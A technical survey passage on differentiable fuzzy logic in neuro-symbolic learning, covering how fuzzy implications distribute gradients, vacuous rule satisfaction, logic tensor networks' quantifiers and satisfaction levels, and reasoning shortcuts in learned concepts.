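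R-implications and S-implications each satisfy a law that the other type can violate. "If p then p" always equals 1 under an R-implication, but when p is 0.5, it equals 0.75 under Reichenbach and 0.5 under Kleene-Dienes. Every S-implication gives "if a then c" and its contrapositive, "if not c then not a", the same value. Under Goguen, with a = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the original rule has value 0.22 and the contrapositive 0.125. The Łukasiewicz implication satisfies both laws.

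Only Kleene-Dienes gives the same answer whether one rounds before or after applying it, because it uses just a maximum and 1 − a. The R-implications can give very different answers. If a is 0.4 and c is 0.1, both round to false, which makes the classical rule true, but the Gödel value is 0.1 and the Goguen value is 0.25, which both round to false.

### One doubtful raven

The table uses the rule "all ravens are black" and an object for which the network outputs 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black". It gives the rule's truth value for this object and the derivative of that value with respect to each output. Training raises an output if its derivative is positive and lowers it if the derivative is negative. The last column shows the final outputs if training adjusts them directly, in small steps, until the rule is completely true.

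| Implication | Truth value | Derivative for "black" | Derivative for "raven" | Final "raven" and "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 and 1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.28 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.41 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 1 | −1 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| Gödel | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Goguen | 0.22 | 1.11 | −0.25 | 0.65 and 0.65 |

One sensible repair is to keep "raven" and change "not black" to "black" (modus ponens). The other is to keep "not black" and change "raven" to "not a raven" (modus tollens). Van Krieken and colleagues add two less useful possibilities, that both outputs are wrong or that the object is a real exception and needs no repair.

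Kleene-Dienes changes only one side at a time, whichever is closer to satisfying the rule. Here it raises "black", but if "raven" were 0.79 rather than 0.9, it would lower "raven" instead. Łukasiewicz changes both sides equally, which amounts to treating both outputs as unreliable.

The Reichenbach derivatives look the most reasonable. The derivative for the conclusion is a, so a confident "raven" raises "black" strongly. The derivative for the condition is −(1 − c), so a confident "not black" lowers "raven" strongly. But both changes happen at once. Training with these derivatives keeps a² − (1 − c)² constant at its starting value, 0.9² − 0.8² = 0.17, so when "black" reaches 1, "raven" has fallen to √0.17, or about 0.41. The object is now classified as black and probably not a raven, although the evidence for calling it black was that it looked like a raven. Van Krieken and colleagues describe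 the same effect starting from 0.6 and 0.5.

The two pure R-implications do worst when the condition is nearly false. Suppose "raven" (a) is 0.1 and "black" (c) is 0. Both values are low, so little needs correcting. The Gödel implication still pushes "black" up with a derivative of 1, as it does whenever a > c. Its derivative for the condition is always 0, so it never lowers "raven". Goguen's derivative for the conclusion is 1/a, which is 10 here and grows without limit as a approaches 0, so training pushes harder to call an object black the less it looks like a raven.

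Every R-implication also has zero gradient once a ≤ c. An object with "raven" at 0.499 and "black" at 0.5 satisfies the rule completely, even though both values indicate near-total uncertainty.

### Most objects are not ravens

Van Krieken and colleagues argue that denying the condition is usually the right repair, because there are far more non-black things that aren't ravens than there are ravens. Suppose that one object in a thousand is a raven and that the network misclassifies 1% of the others as ravens. It then labels about eleven of the thousand objects as ravens, ten of them wrongly. If one of the eleven doesn't look black, it is probably not a raven. The argument weakens as the network gets better at recognizing ravens, but a rule is most useful early in training, when the network is still unreliable.

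They connect this with the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to count as evidence for it. Fuzzy rules behave the same way, because an implication equals 1 when both sides are true and also when both are false. The rule therefore has the same truth value for a network shown a thousand black ravens and one white one as for a network shown a thousand green apples and one white raven.

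The large number of non-ravens becomes a problem because training also acts on objects that already satisfy the rule. Take an apple with "raven" at 0.05 and "black" at 0.1. Its Reichenbach value is 0.955, so it almost fully satisfies the rule, but the derivative for "raven" is −0.9, which is stronger than the −0.8 for the doubtful raven. With a plain sum over objects, a thousand such apples push "raven" down with a total strength of 900.

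Each of those pushes is correct, since an apple is not a raven. But they all change the same weights, so they can also lower the output for real ravens. A network that never classifies anything as a raven satisfies the rule for every object.

### Rules that nothing can break

A rule is vacuously true when nothing meets its condition. In *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He, Dai and Li (2022) call training's tendency to reach this state "implication bias". They demonstrate it with points in four clusters. Each point has a colour and a shape, all blue points are circles, and all circles are blue. The training data label only the shapes. The network at first predicted the colours correctly, but after training with the Reichenbach implication and the single rule "blue things are circles", it no longer predicted blue for any point. Most points were neither blue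 nor circular. Each of these contributed only a small loss, but their gradients added up. With the reverse rule, "circles are blue", the network even got some shapes wrong, although it had labels for them.

Takemura and Inoue (2026) ran a harder test in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They removed the label "6" from a set of handwritten digits and instead gave the network the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network could satisfy the rule by learning to recognize a 6, or by never calling an upside-down image a 9. They measured how often each happened on test images of sixes.

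| Method | Upside-down 6 not called a 9 | 6 recognized | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Logic tensor networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

Without the rule, the network classified about two thirds of the upside-down sixes as nines, which is what they look like. Adding the rule with logic tensor networks, which use fuzzy operators, almost eliminated these correct classifications. The finished network recognizes only about one six in thirteen, but it satisfies the rule for at least 99.6% of the sixes, because a rule holds whenever its condition is false. Checking only how often the rule held would make the network look almost perfect.

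Semantic Loss, which trains on the probability that a rule holds instead of on fuzzy truth values, did no better in this test. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that it gives the same loss as the product operators when every statement occurs only once in the rules, as in the raven rule, so it has the same imbalance between the two sides.

Takemura and Inoue credit their method's success to linking each network output to one logical statement, but their results complicate this explanation. NeurASP has the same kind of link and recognized none of the sixes, while DeepStochLog, which takes a different, probabilistic approach, did best. Takemura and Inoue's method also computes "and" with the Łukasiewicz t-norm, so fuzzy operators alone do not force a network into vacuous solutions.

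### Repairs that reweight the objects

Van Krieken and colleagues designed the sigmoidal implications to weaken the gradient from objects that already satisfy a rule. The construction starts from any implication I and the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

- Subtract one half from the truth value, multiply by a positive number s, and apply the sigmoid. This gives σ(s·(I − ½)).
- The result runs from 1/(1 + e^(s/2)) at I = 0 to e^(s/2)/(1 + e^(s/2)) at I = 1, so it never reaches 0 or 1.
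- Multiply by w and subtract h to stretch it over the full range. Requiring 0 at I = 0 and 1 at I = 1 gives w = (e^(s/2) + 1)/(e^(s/2) − 1) and h = 1/(e^(s/2) − 1).

The sigmoidal implication is therefore

σ_I(a, c) = [(1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s·(I(a, c) − ½)) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1).

When s is close to 0, this function is almost identical to I. As s grows, the curve becomes steeper around one half and flatter at the ends. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to each side of the rule is the corresponding derivative of I multiplied by the same factor. With s = 9, that factor is about 2.3 when I is one half and about 0.1 when I is 0 or 1.

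A sigmoidal implication changes how much each object counts, but not how training divides the correction for any one object, since the factor is the same for both sides. The doubtful raven still ends at 0.41 and 1. A badly broken rule would also get a weak gradient, so van Krieken and colleagues maximize the logarithm of the truth value, which divides the derivative by the truth value itself. With the logarithm, the doubtful raven pushes "raven" down about 3 times as hard as the apple under the ordinary Reichenbach implication, and about 50 times as hard under the sigmoidal version. If there are a thousand apples for each doubtful raven, the apples still outweigh it.

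He and colleagues object that sigmoidal implications remain biased, because the common factor is always positive and so never reverses the push against the condition. That is true, but the size of the push matters more than whether it exists, because no continuous implication can avoid it entirely. When the conclusion is false, the truth value has to fall from 1 to 0 as the condition rises from 0 to 1, so it must slope downwards somewhere. The Gödel implication avoids this slope only because it jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as the condition rises above 0.

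Their own repair keeps the Reichenbach implication and changes the weight of each object directly. One version drops every object whose loss is below a threshold. The other squares the losses, which multiplies each gradient by twice the loss and so shrinks the contribution of objects that nearly satisfy the rule. They tested both on addition equations such as 1 + 5 = 06, with pictures of ten kinds of objects in place of the ten digits. With one labelled picture of each kind, accuracy was 19.0% with the ordinary fuzzy loss and 85.8% with either version.

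The gain nearly vanished with rules such as "a shark is a fish", which carry less information because knowing that a picture shows a fish doesn't determine which kind of fish it is. With one labelled picture for each of a hundred classes, accuracy was 22.9% with the ordinary fuzzy loss, 23.0% without any rules and at most 23.6% with reweighting.

Another remedy is to replace "if" with "if and only if", so that the network can't satisfy the rule by predicting that the condition is false when the conclusion holds. He and colleagues found that this hurts when the list of rules is incomplete, because the stronger statements are then often false. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead adds variables that encode how a rule is satisfied, and reports better accuracy and rule satisfaction. In Takemura and Inoue's test, however,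 this method avoided the nine in 96.9% of cases and recognized none of the sixes. That test used short training runs of five passes through the data, and a method may do better with tuned settings.

### The digit experiments

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, measured where the corrections go when a network learns from a few labels and many unlabelled images. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave the network labels for only 1% of the training images. It had to learn ten predicates, from "zero" to "nine", and an eleventh, "same", for whether two images show the same digit. The rules came in three groups:

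1. If both images show a zero, they show the same digit, and likewise for the other nine digits.
2. If the first image shows a zero and the two show the same digit, the second also shows a zero, and likewise for the other digits.
3. If the first image shows the same digit as the second, the second shows the same digit as the first.

The loss combined classification errors on labelled images with the truth of the rules on unlabelled ones. The experiments varied only the implication, keeping the Yager t-norm with p = 2 for "and" and the logarithm of the product for combining the cases of each rule. The researchers had the labels hidden from the network, so they could check each correction. They counted raising a conclusion as correct if the conclusion was true, and lowering a condition as correct if the condition was false. The percentages below weight each correction by the size of its gradient.

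| Implication | Digit accuracy | Share of the gradient on the conclusion | Correct on the conclusion | Correct on the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 95.0% | – | – | – |
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1% | 10% | 88% | 97% |
| Reichenbach | 96.9% | 8% | 85% | 99% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Gödel | 90.6% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Goguen | 94.0% | 86% | 1% | 97% |

The network performed worse with the Gödel and Goguen implications than without any rules. Both put most of the gradient on the conclusion, and nearly all of that gradient was wrong. Random corrections to the conclusion would be right about 10% of the time, because a random image has a one in ten chance of showing a given digit.

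The Gödel and Łukasiewicz implications have identical derivatives for the conclusion and differ only in that Łukasiewicz also lowers the condition. That difference raised accuracy from 90.6% to 97.0%, even though 97% of Łukasiewicz's gradient on the conclusion was wrong. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that researchers should embrace modus tollens, since most of the useful learning in these experiments came from denying conditions.

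Corrections to the condition scored high mainly because the conditions were rarely true. Two random images both show a zero only about one time in a hundred, so always treating the condition as false in the first group of rules would be right about 99% of the time.

The sigmoidal version of Reichenbach reached 97.3% with s = 9, the highest accuracy of any implication tested. It classified about 30 more of MNIST's 10,000 test images correctly than Łukasiewicz did. As s increased, a larger share of the gradient went to the conclusion, and the corrections to both sides became less accurate. The network's accuracy still peaked at s = 9, even though the corrections there were less accurate than those of the plain Reichenbach implication. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that corrections made when the network is already confident are nearly always right but teach it little. The sigmoidal version's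 advantage depends on the training method. In their longer study, which used the Adam optimizer and a slightly different "and" operator, the plain and sigmoidal versions tied at 96.3%.

With the sigmoidal implication, accuracy was 95.9% after removing the first group of rules, 96.3% after removing the second, and 97.1% after removing the third. Using only the first group gave 95.6%. The digit predicates in that group appear only in the condition, so these rules can supply examples of pairs that are not both zeros, but cannot supply a new example of a zero. About 95% of the gradient went to the condition, and practically all of it was correct.

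Denying conditions therefore helped in these experiments but ruined the network in Takemura and Inoue's, probably because the labels differed. Van Krieken and colleagues had labelled examples of all ten digits, so a network that stopped predicting zero would have had a higher loss on the labelled images. Takemura and Inoue had no labelled sixes, so ignoring that digit did not increase the supervised loss.

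### The best learners break the usual laws

The longer study also compared sets of operators. In a symmetric set, "and", "or", "for all", "there exists" and the implication all come from the same t-norm. With S-implications, the product set reached 96.5% on the rules about same digits, compared with 95.3% for the minimum set, 94.9% for the Łukasiewicz set and 95.2% without rules. A second problem used the predicate "these two digits sum to nine", with the rules that every digit has such a partner and that the pair must be 0 and 9, or 1 and 8, and so on. On this problem, the product set reached 96.1% and the other two stayed at 95.2%.

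Further experiments mixed operators without regard to whether they made logical sense together. The best mixture used the logarithm of the product for "for all", a kind of average for "there exists", the Yager operators with p = 1.5 for "and" and "or", and the sigmoidal Reichenbach implication. It reached 97.7% accuracy on the second problem and 98.0% with both sets of rules together, which cut the error rate from about 5% to 2%. Ladder networks, which use no logical rules, still did better, reaching 98.9% from only 100 labelled images.

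An operator's performance depended heavily on the operators used with it, so ranking them individually would not have predicted which combinations worked. The product was the only t-norm that worked well throughout a symmetric set. But when van Krieken and colleagues put the product "and" and "or" into the mixture, accuracy on the second problem fell to 20.3%, while the Łukasiewicz pair reached 97.0%.

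"Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators" reports that the largest improvements required combinations of operators that no longer satisfy the usual logical laws. In the mixture, "if raven then black" and "not raven, or black" are different functions, with values of 0.11 and 0.24 for the doubtful raven. The sigmoidal implication also loses the law that "if true then c" equals c. With s = 9, a completely true condition and a conclusion of 0.2 give the implication a value of 0.05 instead of 0.2.

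If a hidden unit computed this function permanently, the label "if raven then black" would be correct for inputs of exactly 0 or 1, because the function matches the classical truth table there. Its output would also fall on the same side of one half as that of the plain Reichenbach implication, since the sigmoid transformation leaves one half unchanged. At intermediate values, the label would need the formula beside it, and a reader could not safely rewrite it as an "or".

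In these experiments, the operators belong to the loss, and the finished network contains only the predicates. A reader can therefore discard the training operators, round the outputs to true or false and check the rules with classical logic, just as one can read a classifier's outputs without the cross-entropy loss used to train it. This argument is correct about the connectives, and it removes most of the worry about operators that break logical laws.

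The choice of operators still matters, because it affects the predicates the network learns. Training with Łukasiewicz can stop with "raven" and "black" both at 0.55, where the Łukasiewicz rule is completely true. The same outputs make the rule true to degree 0.75 under Reichenbach and 0.55 under Kleene-Dienes, and a small change in the image could make the rounded rule false. Switching to classical logic after training doesn't remove vacuous truth either, since classical logic also counts a rule with a false condition as true. Takemura and Inoue's measurements suggest a better check, which is to take images whose human labels meet the condition and count how often the network reports both the condition and the conclusion.

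## Logic tensor networks: quantifiers as averages and predicates as networks

An implication gives the rule "all ravens are black" a separate truth value for each object, and these values must then be combined into one for the whole rule. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses a kind of average, so a "for all" rule can have a high truth value even though some objects break it completely. The framework trains neural networks on examples and logical rules together. An earlier paper with the same title (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) introduced it, with every predicate a network of one particular form. In the 2020 version, a predicate can be any network whose output lies between 0 and 1. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) lists applications in image interpretation, recommendation systems and medicine.

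### From objects to a satisfaction level

Users write their rules in a language called Real Logic, where every symbol stands for numbers or for a function on numbers. A set of rules becomes a training signal in six steps:

1. An object is a vector or a larger array of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image.
2. A variable is a finite list of objects, such as the 64 examples in a training batch.
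3. A predicate is a function, usually a neural network, that takes one or more objects and returns a truth value.
4. A connective combines truth values for every combination of objects. With three people and two towns, "x is old and y is large" produces a table of six truth values.
5. A quantifier reduces the table along one variable. "For every person there is a town" first reduces each person's row to one number and then combines the three results.
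6. A final aggregator combines the truth values of all the formulas into one number, the satisfaction level. The loss is 1 minus this number.

Gradient descent on this loss adjusts the weights inside the predicates. Ordinary training labels are also written as formulas. For example, the formula "every image in this list is a nine" applies to a list of the images that people have labelled as nines.

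Real Logic also has guarded quantifiers, which apply only to objects that meet a yes-or-no condition. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects, for which the property has truth values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Only the last two objects meet the condition. With the Reichenbach implication and a plain average, "if the condition holds, so does the property" has a truth value of (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.83. The guarded version averages only the last two values and gives 0.75. The difference grows with the number of objects that fail the condition. If 998 objects failed it instead of one, the implication would have a truth value of 0.9995, and the guarded version would still give 0.75.

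No gradient passes through the condition of a guarded rule, so training can't directly satisfy the rule by making the condition false. But if no object meets the condition, "for all" returns 1 by convention, and the rule is still vacuously true.

### "For all" and "there exists"

For truth values a₁ to aₙ and an exponent p of at least 1, the two quantifiers are generalized means:

- "there exists": ((a₁^p + ... + aₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)
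- "for all": 1 − (((1 − a₁)^p + ... + (1 − aₙ)^p)/n)^(1/p)

The second formula applies the first to the shortfalls from 1, because "all are black" means there is no object that isn't black. At p = 1, both formulas give the ordinary average. As p grows, "there exists" approaches the maximum and "for all" approaches the minimum.

Suppose that 99 of 100 objects satisfy a property fully and one doesn't satisfy it at all. With p = 2, the squared shortfalls add up to 1 and their average is 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so "for all" evaluates to 0.90. The table also shows the opposite case, where only one object has the property.

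| Exponent | "For all", with one exception in 100 | "There exists", with one example in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| p = 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| p = 6 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Minimum or maximum | 0 | 1 |

In classical logic, the "for all" statement is false and the "there exists" statement is true. Even at p = 6, both values would round to the wrong answer. With one exception among n objects, "for all" has the value 1 − n^(−1/p), which is below one half only if p is greater than log₂ n. This threshold is about 6.6 for 100 objects and about 20 for a million.

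Badreddine and colleagues acknowledge that "for all" doesn't keep its usual meaning. They write that with a low p it means the property holds for some objects, and with a higher p that it holds for most. They mostly train with p = 2 and use p = 5 to query a trained network, because an exception should count for more in a query than in training.

The exponent also determines which objects training changes. At p = 1, each of the 100 objects gets a derivative of 0.01, even those that already satisfy the rule. At p = 2, the exception gets 0.1 and the other 99 get zero. A very high p would concentrate training on the worst cases, as the minimum does, and Badreddine and colleagues warn that optimizers then tend to get stuck.

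### Keeping truth values away from 0 and 1

For the connectives, Badreddine and colleagues recommend the product family with the Reichenbach implication, which van Krieken and colleagues had found to be the best matched set. The gradient vanishes for "a and b" when both are 0, for "a or b" when both are 1, and for "if a then c" when a is 0 and c is 1. Only the first case hurts learning, because in the other two the formula is already completely true.

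The generalized means have a different problem. With p = 2, the derivative of "for all" divides by the root of the average squared shortfall, which approaches 0 as all the objects approach full truth. Badreddine and colleagues call this an exploding gradient. The full derivative never exceeds n^(−1/p), because it is also multiplied by the object's own shortfall. But when every value is exactly 1, the computer multiplies infinity by zero, which does not give a valid number.

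Logic tensor networks address this problem by shifting the inputs slightly before applying an operator. For a small positive ε, the upward shift replaces an input a with (1 − ε)a + ε, which is never below ε, and the downward shift replaces it with (1 − ε)a, which is never above 1 − ε. "And" and "there exists" use the upward shift, while "or" and "for all" use the downward one. Implication shifts its condition up and its conclusion down.

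If ε is 0.01, the derivative of "a and b" at the corner where both are 0 rises from 0 to 0.0099, so training can leave that corner, but slowly. The shift also changes the values. When a is 0.5, "a and true" gives 0.505, so this "and" is not strictly a t-norm, and a "for all" gives 0.99 even when the predicate is fully true of every object. With a much smaller ε these errors hardly matter to a reader, whereas the choice of p can change a reading from 0.99 to 0.54.

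### Reading a satisfaction of 0.9

If p is known, a truth value of 0.9 for a "for all" rule limits the share of objects with a truth value of 0.5 or below. Each such object has a shortfall of at least 0.5, so it adds at least 0.5^p to the sum, and the average of all the terms is 0.1^p. The share of such objects is therefore at most 0.2^p. This limit is 20% for p = 1, 4% for p = 2 and less than one in 10,000 for p = 6.

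Within that limit, very different situations can give the same truth value. With 100 objects and p = 2, the rule's truth value is 0.9 if every object is at 0.9, if four are at 0.5 and the rest at 1, or if one is at 0 and the rest at 1. If the rule is about whether a patient may receive a drug, the single object at 0 could be a fatal error, while having every object at 0.9 might be harmless.

The limit also applies only to the objects in the list and the truth values the network assigns. A rule about ravens can have a truth value of 0.9 on a list that contains no ravens. A high value for "this image is a nine" also doesn't show that the predicate recognizes nines. Badreddine and colleagues describe truth values as the system's degree of confidence, and a network can assign high confidence to a false statement.

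Failures are harder to see in the overall satisfaction level, because it averages a second time, across rules. With ten rules, nine of them perfect, and p = 2 throughout, an overall level of 0.9 allows the tenth rule to be as low as 0.68, so it could fail completely for one object in ten. With a hundred rules, the same overall level allows one rule to be false for every object. Rinaldi and Serafini warn that some formulas can stay poorly satisfied while the total rises, and their software reports the satisfaction of each formula separately.

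### What the experiments measured

Badreddine and colleagues demonstrate the framework on small tasks. In some, they compare a predicate with human labels, and in others they measure only how well the network satisfies its own rules.

| Task | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Classify iris flowers into three species | Accuracy near 100% on test data, satisfaction above 0.8 | Correctness of the predicate, and rule satisfaction |
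| Label 200 crabs by colour and sex | Accuracy and satisfaction both rise in training | Correctness of the predicates, and rule satisfaction |
| Add handwritten digits | 98.0% of sums correct with 30,000 training examples | Task accuracy |
| Predict house prices | Predictions correlate strongly with real prices | Task accuracy, and rule satisfaction |
| Group 200 points into four clusters | Satisfaction of 0.857 | Rule satisfaction |
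| Infer who has cancer among 14 invented people | Most rules hold after training | Rule satisfaction |

The iris result shows that accuracy and satisfaction can differ a lot. If a classifier gives every correct answer a truth value of 0.7, all its answers are right but the satisfaction is only 0.7.

In the clustering task, 0.857 is about as high as the score can go. Two of the four rules are that every point belongs to some cluster and that every cluster contains some point. With four equal clusters, only a quarter of the candidates satisfy each "there exists", so at p = 6 both rules score (1/4)^(1/6), or 0.79, even if the clustering is perfect. Combining these with the other two rules at 1 gives about 0.85. A network that fails completely at one task can therefore score higher (0.9) than one that succeeds completely at another (0.857).

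In the crab task, one training rule was that no crab is both blue and orange. Badreddine and colleagues also queried a formula that was not explicitly among the rules, "if a crab is blue, it is not orange", and its truth value rose during training. This is weak evidence that the network inferred anything, because under the product operators both formulas equal 1 − ab, where a and b are the truth values of "blue" and "orange". The query differed from the training rule only in using a stricter "for all". The queries "every blue crab is orange" and "every blue crab is male" are more informative, and their truth values fell, as they should.

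The house-price task has a predicate that is a fixed formula instead of a learned network. "The predicted price equals the real price" has the truth value e^(−0.05d), where d is the difference between the two prices. Because this formula defines the predicate, its label is exact, and a value of 0.9 always means an error of about 2.1 price units.

### Adding handwritten digits

Digit addition is the hardest of these tests for the predicates, because the training data give only pairs of images and their totals, with no labels for single digits. The rule is that some pair of digits has the given total, with the first image showing the first digit and the second image showing the second. For a total of 3, the guard leaves four pairs: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. In a harder version, the images form two-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct totals on test images.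 The baseline is an ordinary network without the rule, and DeepProbLog is a system that uses probabilistic logic.

| Method | One digit, 30,000 examples | One digit, 3,000 examples | Two digits, 15,000 examples | Two digits, 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.95 | 70.59 | 47.19 | 2.07 |
| Logic tensor network | 98.04 | 93.49 | 95.37 | 88.21 |
| DeepProbLog | 97.20 | 92.18 | 95.16 | 87.21 |

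The rule helps most when examples are scarce. The logic tensor network's figures are somewhat inflated because Badreddine and colleagues averaged only the best 10 of 15 runs, and training got stuck in about one run in five. They selected the baseline's runs in the same way but took DeepProbLog's results from its paper.

These percentages measure how often the total is correct, but in this task they are also good evidence of how well the network recognises individual digits. The program predicts a digit for each image and adds the predictions, so it uses the predicate exactly as labelled. A network that consistently read 3 as 5 would get the wrong total whenever both images showed a 3. Other tasks constrain the meaning of the predicates less tightly.

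The truth value of the rule is harder to interpret than the accuracy. If the network reads both images perfectly and the total is 3, one of the four possible pairs is true, so "there exists" has a truth value of 0.25 at p = 1 and 0.79 at p = 6. For a total of 9, which has ten possible pairs, the values are 0.10 and 0.68. Badreddine and colleagues found that p = 1 trained the network adequately but gave a satisfaction value with no useful meaning for reasoning. Starting at p = 2 worked poorly because training then reinforced whichever digits the random starting weights favoured. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 worked best.

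### True readings that the rules don't imply

In the example with 14 people, the rules include "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking spreads among friends", and some of the given facts contradict them. The trained network predicted cancer for the smokers in a group for which it had no cancer data, which is consistent with the rules. The truth value of the query "everyone with cancer smokes" also approached 1, although none of the rules implies it.

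Badreddine and colleagues examine this problem in a case with two statements and one rule, "A or B". Both start at 0. Under the product operators, the derivative is 1 − b for A and 1 − a for B, so training raises both equally until they are fully true. This happened in all ten runs. Someone who then queried A would find it true and might conclude that it follows from the rule, although the rule also holds when A is false and B is true.

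They propose searching for a counterexample instead. The program lowers the truth value of the query while a penalty keeps the satisfaction of the rules above a threshold, here 0.95. It found a counterexample with A at 0 and B at 1. If the search fails, they assume that the conclusion follows, but gradient descent can miss a counterexample. An overseer who only wants to know what one trained network outputs can query it, whereas the search is useful for testing a claim that the rules guarantee the output.

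### Rules for hospital and business records

In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) use the events recorded so far in a case, such as a hospital stay or a loan application, to predict how it will end. One of their example rules is that patients over 60 who don't receive antibiotics within two hours of surgery will have complications. They tested the method on four real event logs and measured accuracy and F1 scores.

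On a log of sepsis cases, a logic tensor network that learned only from the recorded outcomes had an F1 score of 69.1. Adding the rules in the ordinary way lowered the F1 score to 18.8 and accuracy to 21%. De Santis and colleagues blame vacuous satisfaction. In their antibiotics example, however, the network can't make the condition false, because the patient's age and the waiting time come from the record. It can satisfy the rule only by making the conclusion true, for instance by predicting complications for everyone. With two possible outcomes, an accuracy of 21% is consistent with a network that gives almost every case the same answer.

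Their remedy starts with five passes through the data in which the recorded outcomes have a weight of 0.8 in the satisfaction level and the rules have 0.2. The program then scores each rule on separate validation cases using m·e^(−λv), where m and v are the mean and variance of the rule's truth value and λ is 1 or 2. It drops the rules that score below a threshold and continues training with the others. This raised the F1 score on the sepsis log to 75.8, compared with 70.6 for the same type of network without logic. De Santis and colleagues didn't test the weighting and the pruning separately, so either could be responsible for most of the recovery.

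The pruning score shows that satisfaction is easy to misread. A rule whose condition never occurs is true for every case, so its mean is 1, its variance is 0, and it gets the highest possible score. A rule that is completely true for 90% of cases and completely false for the rest gets 0.82 with λ = 1. The score therefore favours rules that the network already satisfies, even if they are useless or the network satisfies them for the wrong reason.

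In a second test, the method scored 90.0 on the sepsis log and the ordinary network scored 73.3. De Santis and colleagues had enriched the test set with cases that follow the rules, which favours a network trained on those rules. Both tests measure the accuracy of the final prediction, not how often the trained network follows a rule, so the evidence that it adheres to the rules is indirect.

### Rules about time and order

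Rinaldi and Serafini's 2026 extension adds named dimensions, such as time steps or positions in a sequence, so that a rule can refer to "the next frame". Their running example uses short videos, some of which show a handwritten digit gradually appearing. One network recognizes the digit in a frame, another computes whether that digit is "complete", and a third evaluates the whole video. The rules are that if a frame is complete, the next one is too, that the first frame is incomplete and the last one complete, and that complete frames show the digit named in the video's label.

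The paper is a guide to a software library and reports no measurements. Its default implication is Goguen's, whereas the 2020 recommendation was Reichenbach's. In the digit experiments by van Krieken and colleagues, Goguen's implication gave lower accuracy than training without rules. Two systems that use logic tensor networks can therefore learn differently from the same written rule.

The library also has a classical setting for evaluation, which uses the minimum for "for all", so a single complete exception gives 0. This setting doesn't round intermediate values, so an inspector should still round the predicates' outputs first.

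In the video example, people label only the whole video, so the rules alone determine what "complete" means. A network that classifies a frame as complete as soon as the digit is recognizable could satisfy every rule. Detecting this would require comparing the network's output with frames that people had labelled as complete or incomplete, and Rinaldi and Serafini don't describe doing so.

Another limit is that the three networks are separate, and the rules connect them only through the loss. Changing the output of "complete" after training would change the truth values of the rules, but the network that judges the whole video would still give the same answer. A rule that links the two predicates therefore describes how their outputs agree, not a step in how the system reaches its answer.

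## Rules satisfied by predicates that mean something else

Suppose a network is trained on pairs of images, each image showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and the training data specify only whether exactly one image in each pair is a 1. A network that classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still answers correctly every time, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ. In that network, a unit labelled "the first image is a 1 and the second is not" would be active for a 0 followed by a 1, so the label would be false for that pair even though the unit computes "and" and "not" exactly.

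This is the smallest case of a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines concepts as the named properties a network must recognize, such as which digit an image shows. A shortcut is a reading of the concepts that gets the best possible score on the training answers but differs from the true one. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the score is already perfect.

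Predicates that mean something else cause harm when someone relies on their names. In one published example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse its predicates in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Someone inspecting the original car's reasoning would have seen "red light" as the reason it stopped in front of a pedestrian.

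### Counting the alternative meanings

For a small rule set, one can count the shortcuts before training. Two images give four possible pairs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A network that looks at both images together could read each pair as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. A reading fits the training answers if it never changes the answer, so 00 and 11 must each be read as 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 must each be read as 01 or 10. Each pair has two options, so 2⁴ = 16 readings fit, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

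Let β(g) be the answer the rules give for a combination of concepts g, and let α(g) be the network's reading of g. The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that satisfy β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, minus 1 for the correct reading. If M combinations share an answer and all occur in the training data, they multiply the number of such functions by M^M.

The count falls sharply if one network classifies each image separately. For the pairs of 0s and 1s, the network can only label both digits correctly, swap them, label every image 0 or label every image 1. The last two fail on mixed pairs, so only the correct reading and the swap remain. The table gives the number of readings that fit, including the correct one, when every combination occurs in training.

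| Training answer | Images read together | Images read separately by one network |
|---|---|---|
| Is exactly one of two images a 1? | 16 | 2 |
| Is the number of 1s among three images odd? | 65,536 | 1 |
| What is the sum of two digits from 0 to 9? | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 |

The swap fails with three images because it turns three 1s into three 0s, and an odd number of 1s into an even one.

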